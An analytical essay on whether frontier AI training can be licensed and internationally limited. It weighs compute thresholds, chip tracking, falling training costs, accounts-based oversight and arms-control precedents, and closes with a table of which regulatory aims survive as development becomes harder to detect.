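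Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the same link between size and control to argue for licensing. Frontier training relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so a regulator can concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield expected training runs to keep growing, with a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, which would need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

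Belfield also said that large improvements in algorithms, or progress in spreading training over many sites, would weaken the case. The first has partly happened, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Belfield's picture of the biggest companies remains accurate because they are still building, but it no longer describes everyone who could train a model as good as those companies' models were a year or two ago.

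Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt for other reasons as well that approval regulation suits AI. Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do this because new medicines are hard to conceal. A company has to claim a patent to protect its profits, and it registers the drug before testing it on people. Patients also want insurers to pay for the drug, and insurers pay only for drugs on their lists.

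Frontier AI lacks most of these supports. A laboratory can keep a new model quiet, and many small laboratories may become able to build one. Regulators have trouble saying when a modified model counts as a new product. A medicine that fails its trials poses little danger on the shelf, but an unreleased model can be stolen and used, so the regulator may have to control training as well as sale. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that licensing of any kind depends on "institutions of detection".

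Carpenter and Ezell don't regard the detection problem as insoluble. Large training runs may be visible to whoever supplies the computing, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. The FDA's powers also grew slowly. The 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a medicine works until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of agreed measures of catastrophic risk is at least as serious as detection, and a regulator that could find every developer would still have that problem.

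### Could accounts replace size?

Banking is the best counterexample to the premise that licensing works only when the activity is physically large. A bank doesn't need conspicuous facilities, yet unlicensed deposit-taking is rare because a bank needs depositors and access to payments. The leading AI companies likewise have customers, investors and, in Anthropic's case, a draft share prospectus. Even if every future Claude model could be trained in a modest building, governments would still know how to find Anthropic. A licence attached to the company, for example above a certain level of research spending, would not depend on satellites.

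Building such a system would take time. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures about each bank every quarter. AI developers have no similar habit of reporting, and some may not record the internal tests a regulator would want to read.

The larger difficulty is that accounts expose only firms that want customers, investors and legal status. A banker who operates outside the banking system loses most of what makes banking profitable. An AI developer loses less by staying out of the market, because a secret model can still write code or do research for its owner. A company that needs outside money may have trouble keeping a training run secret, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip rental. But if the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold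 a year, that capability will cost about $16 million in two years, which many wealthy people could pay themselves.

The other gap is lawful avoidance. Any spending test or compute threshold faces Goodhart's boundary problem, in which rules push business just outside their reach. A regulator can use accounts to see which firms are gathering just outside the limit, and then move it. Accounts work badly against firms that operate in secret.

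### Could chip tracking outlast visible buildings?

Enforcement can also rely on the size of chip factories instead of data centres. In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, an authority that directs every new AI chip to a monitored site has to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory might become feasible, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

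This is the strongest reply to the argument from size, and it means that a limit could last after satellites stop being useful. Its weakness is the chips that left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of them to stay untraced, enough to support about 30 large runs at once today. Tracking would stop that stock from growing, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, the same chips could support about 280 runs of equal capability two years later.

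Hidden developers' share of the world's computing power would meanwhile shrink. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a million chips go from 5 per cent of the total to 0.8 per cent in two years. They would therefore fall further behind the leaders while becoming better able to reproduce what the leaders can do now. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to specialised AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics processors could be enough for a violation. If they could, tracking would have to cover a product that millions of households own.

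Governments could instead try to slow the fall in the compute that training requires. Mark and Scher discuss classifying AI research, following the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act, which made sensitive nuclear research secret. Plan A would do the opposite and publish new algorithms. American courts presume that a ban on publishing is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Secrecy would also be hard to enforce, because many advances need only a few chips, and an authority that can't find small training sites would be no better at finding small research groups.

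The limit will last longer if many of the efficiency gains don't apply at small sites. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

### Finding an operator without stopping it

Belfield argues that visibility enables control, but pirate radio shows that finding violators doesn't always stop them. American agents can locate almost any pirate station, yet some stay on the air for years because the fines go uncollected.

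Large AI companies are much easier to punish than pirate broadcasters. They have assets, public reputations and other products to protect, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable when the government required it. Belfield would also let only developers who accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, a penalty that needs no court. That would work on a company planning its next data centre, but a developer who already has enough chips could ignore it. Confiscating a finished model would not help if copies exist.

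### A limit on lawful firms alone

The American quota on oxycodone restricts licensed manufacturers even though illegal laboratories ignore it. An entry limit can therefore bind licensed firms even if the authority does not find the unlicensed ones, but its value depends on how much harm the unlicensed ones can do.

Illicit fentanyl did so much harm that the drug quota couldn't contain the crisis. A limit on a handful of AI companies might achieve a good deal if the worry is that they are racing each other to build systems nobody can control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Their companies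 can find each other without satellite surveillance.

Restraint by the leaders also helps everyone behind them. If the leaders stopped at 10^26 FLOP, a hidden 10-megawatt site could catch up in about one year instead of more than three. A limit on lawful firms slows the race among them but shortens their lead over outsiders, so it is worthwhile only while the outsiders are few or far behind.

### Why foreign governments refuse inspectors

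Inside one country, a regulator can make access a condition of the licence. Between rival states, access itself can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why in a model where one state may arm in secret and another may watch it. An agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race. The first state keeps to it if cheating costs more than it brings in. If the future counts as much as the present, the condition is

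[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt. S is the value that the agreement saves, G is how much more the cheat values success than a collapsed agreement, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss, because the agreement ends whether the cheat succeeds or gets caught.

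With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the other side has to notice cheating at least 33 per cent of the time if λ is 0.1, and at least 88 per cent of the time if λ is 0.2. Progress in AI makes the condition harder to meet because shorter training runs raise λ and smaller sites lower τ.

More inspections would raise τ but would also reveal targets to the inspecting state, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose inspections that would detect more than 60 per cent of cheating would also reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second.

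Iraq in the 1990s is a clear example of inspections that threatened the government being inspected. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam himself. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the visits even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took this as proof that the programmes continued. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because hulls took years to build and spies could see them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were.

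*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and predicts that AI will fall in a "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell military AI from civilian AI, and close inspection would expose a great deal because armed forces and businesses will use AI throughout their operations. Military nuclear technology was also hard to tell from civilian, but states accepted inspectors because reactors reveal little about the rest of an army. An American official remarked in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear plants but could seldom tell what went on inside them without inspection, which is now also true of large data centres.

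Inspectors would have less to check under a limit on training than under the controls on military AI that Vaynman and Volpe have in mind. They would need to know whether a large run took place, but not what the model is for. Negotiators solved a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They had considered inspections anywhere and at any time, but both superpowers came to regard these as too risky. The negotiators settled on a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without exposing the design of others. A power meter at a data centre could serve the same purpose if it proves reliable. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military sites, so that visitors see less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would release only short, checkable statements of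 compliance, possibly even from military data centres with no other outside connection.

All of this applies only to declared sites. The paper on hardware guarantees concedes that such devices can't verify what happens at a secret facility. To search for one, inspectors would need access to suspicious buildings that may have nothing to do with AI, which raises Iraq's objection again. A neutral inspectorate would help if both sides trusted it, though the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq gives them reason not to.

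Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have taken the blunter step of banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell a lorry factory from a tank factory. The AI equivalent would be to shut every large cluster, which governments would refuse mainly because of the harm to civilian users. Political upheaval may change how governments weigh such limits. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

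### Which aims survive

Better algorithms have two effects, which matter differently for different policy aims. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls them the access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, and the performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. The largest investor reaches a new capability first and has moved on to more advanced ones by the time a smaller investor reaches it.

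A limit aimed at the leaders therefore needs a threshold that rises with them. Belfield says the 10^26 FLOP threshold should go up so that it covers only a few systems. A limit aimed at a particular danger, such as the ability to plan a serious cyberattack, needs a threshold that falls, so one threshold can't serve both purposes for long. At threefold progress a year, the falling threshold has to drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two years, and satellites may miss a run of that size.

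| Aim of the limit | If sites shrink below what satellites find | If older or smuggled chips stay untraced | If a foreign government refuses inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before companies sell them | Survives | Survives | Survives for models on the home market |
| Slow a race among a few large companies | Survives | Survives while outsiders stay well behind | Fails if the main rival is in that country |
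| Give defenders time before a capability spreads | Survives, with less time | Survives, with less time | Survives, but nobody knows how much time is left |
| Hold rival governments to a pause | Depends on chip records | Weakens as algorithms improve | Fails, except for what outsiders can see or count |
| Keep a capability from everybody | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Testing before sale is the most durable aim if development becomes less conspicuous, because a seller has to find customers. It also protects against the least, since it doesn't cover a model that its owner keeps for private use. Slowing a race is nearly as durable inside one country, where regulators can use accounts, cloud records and employees instead of overhead imagery.

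Buying time suits an authority that accepts it will eventually lose sight of the activity. Its success depends on what defenders do with the delay, which a licensing office has little control over. Keeping a capability from everybody is the only aim in the table that requires finding every unlicensed developer, and it fails as soon as the necessary training run fits into a site nobody can identify. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, that could happen in about a year, or sooner if a developer is prepared to train slowly. An entry limit on training could never keep back capabilities that a few days of fine-tuning can add to a published model.
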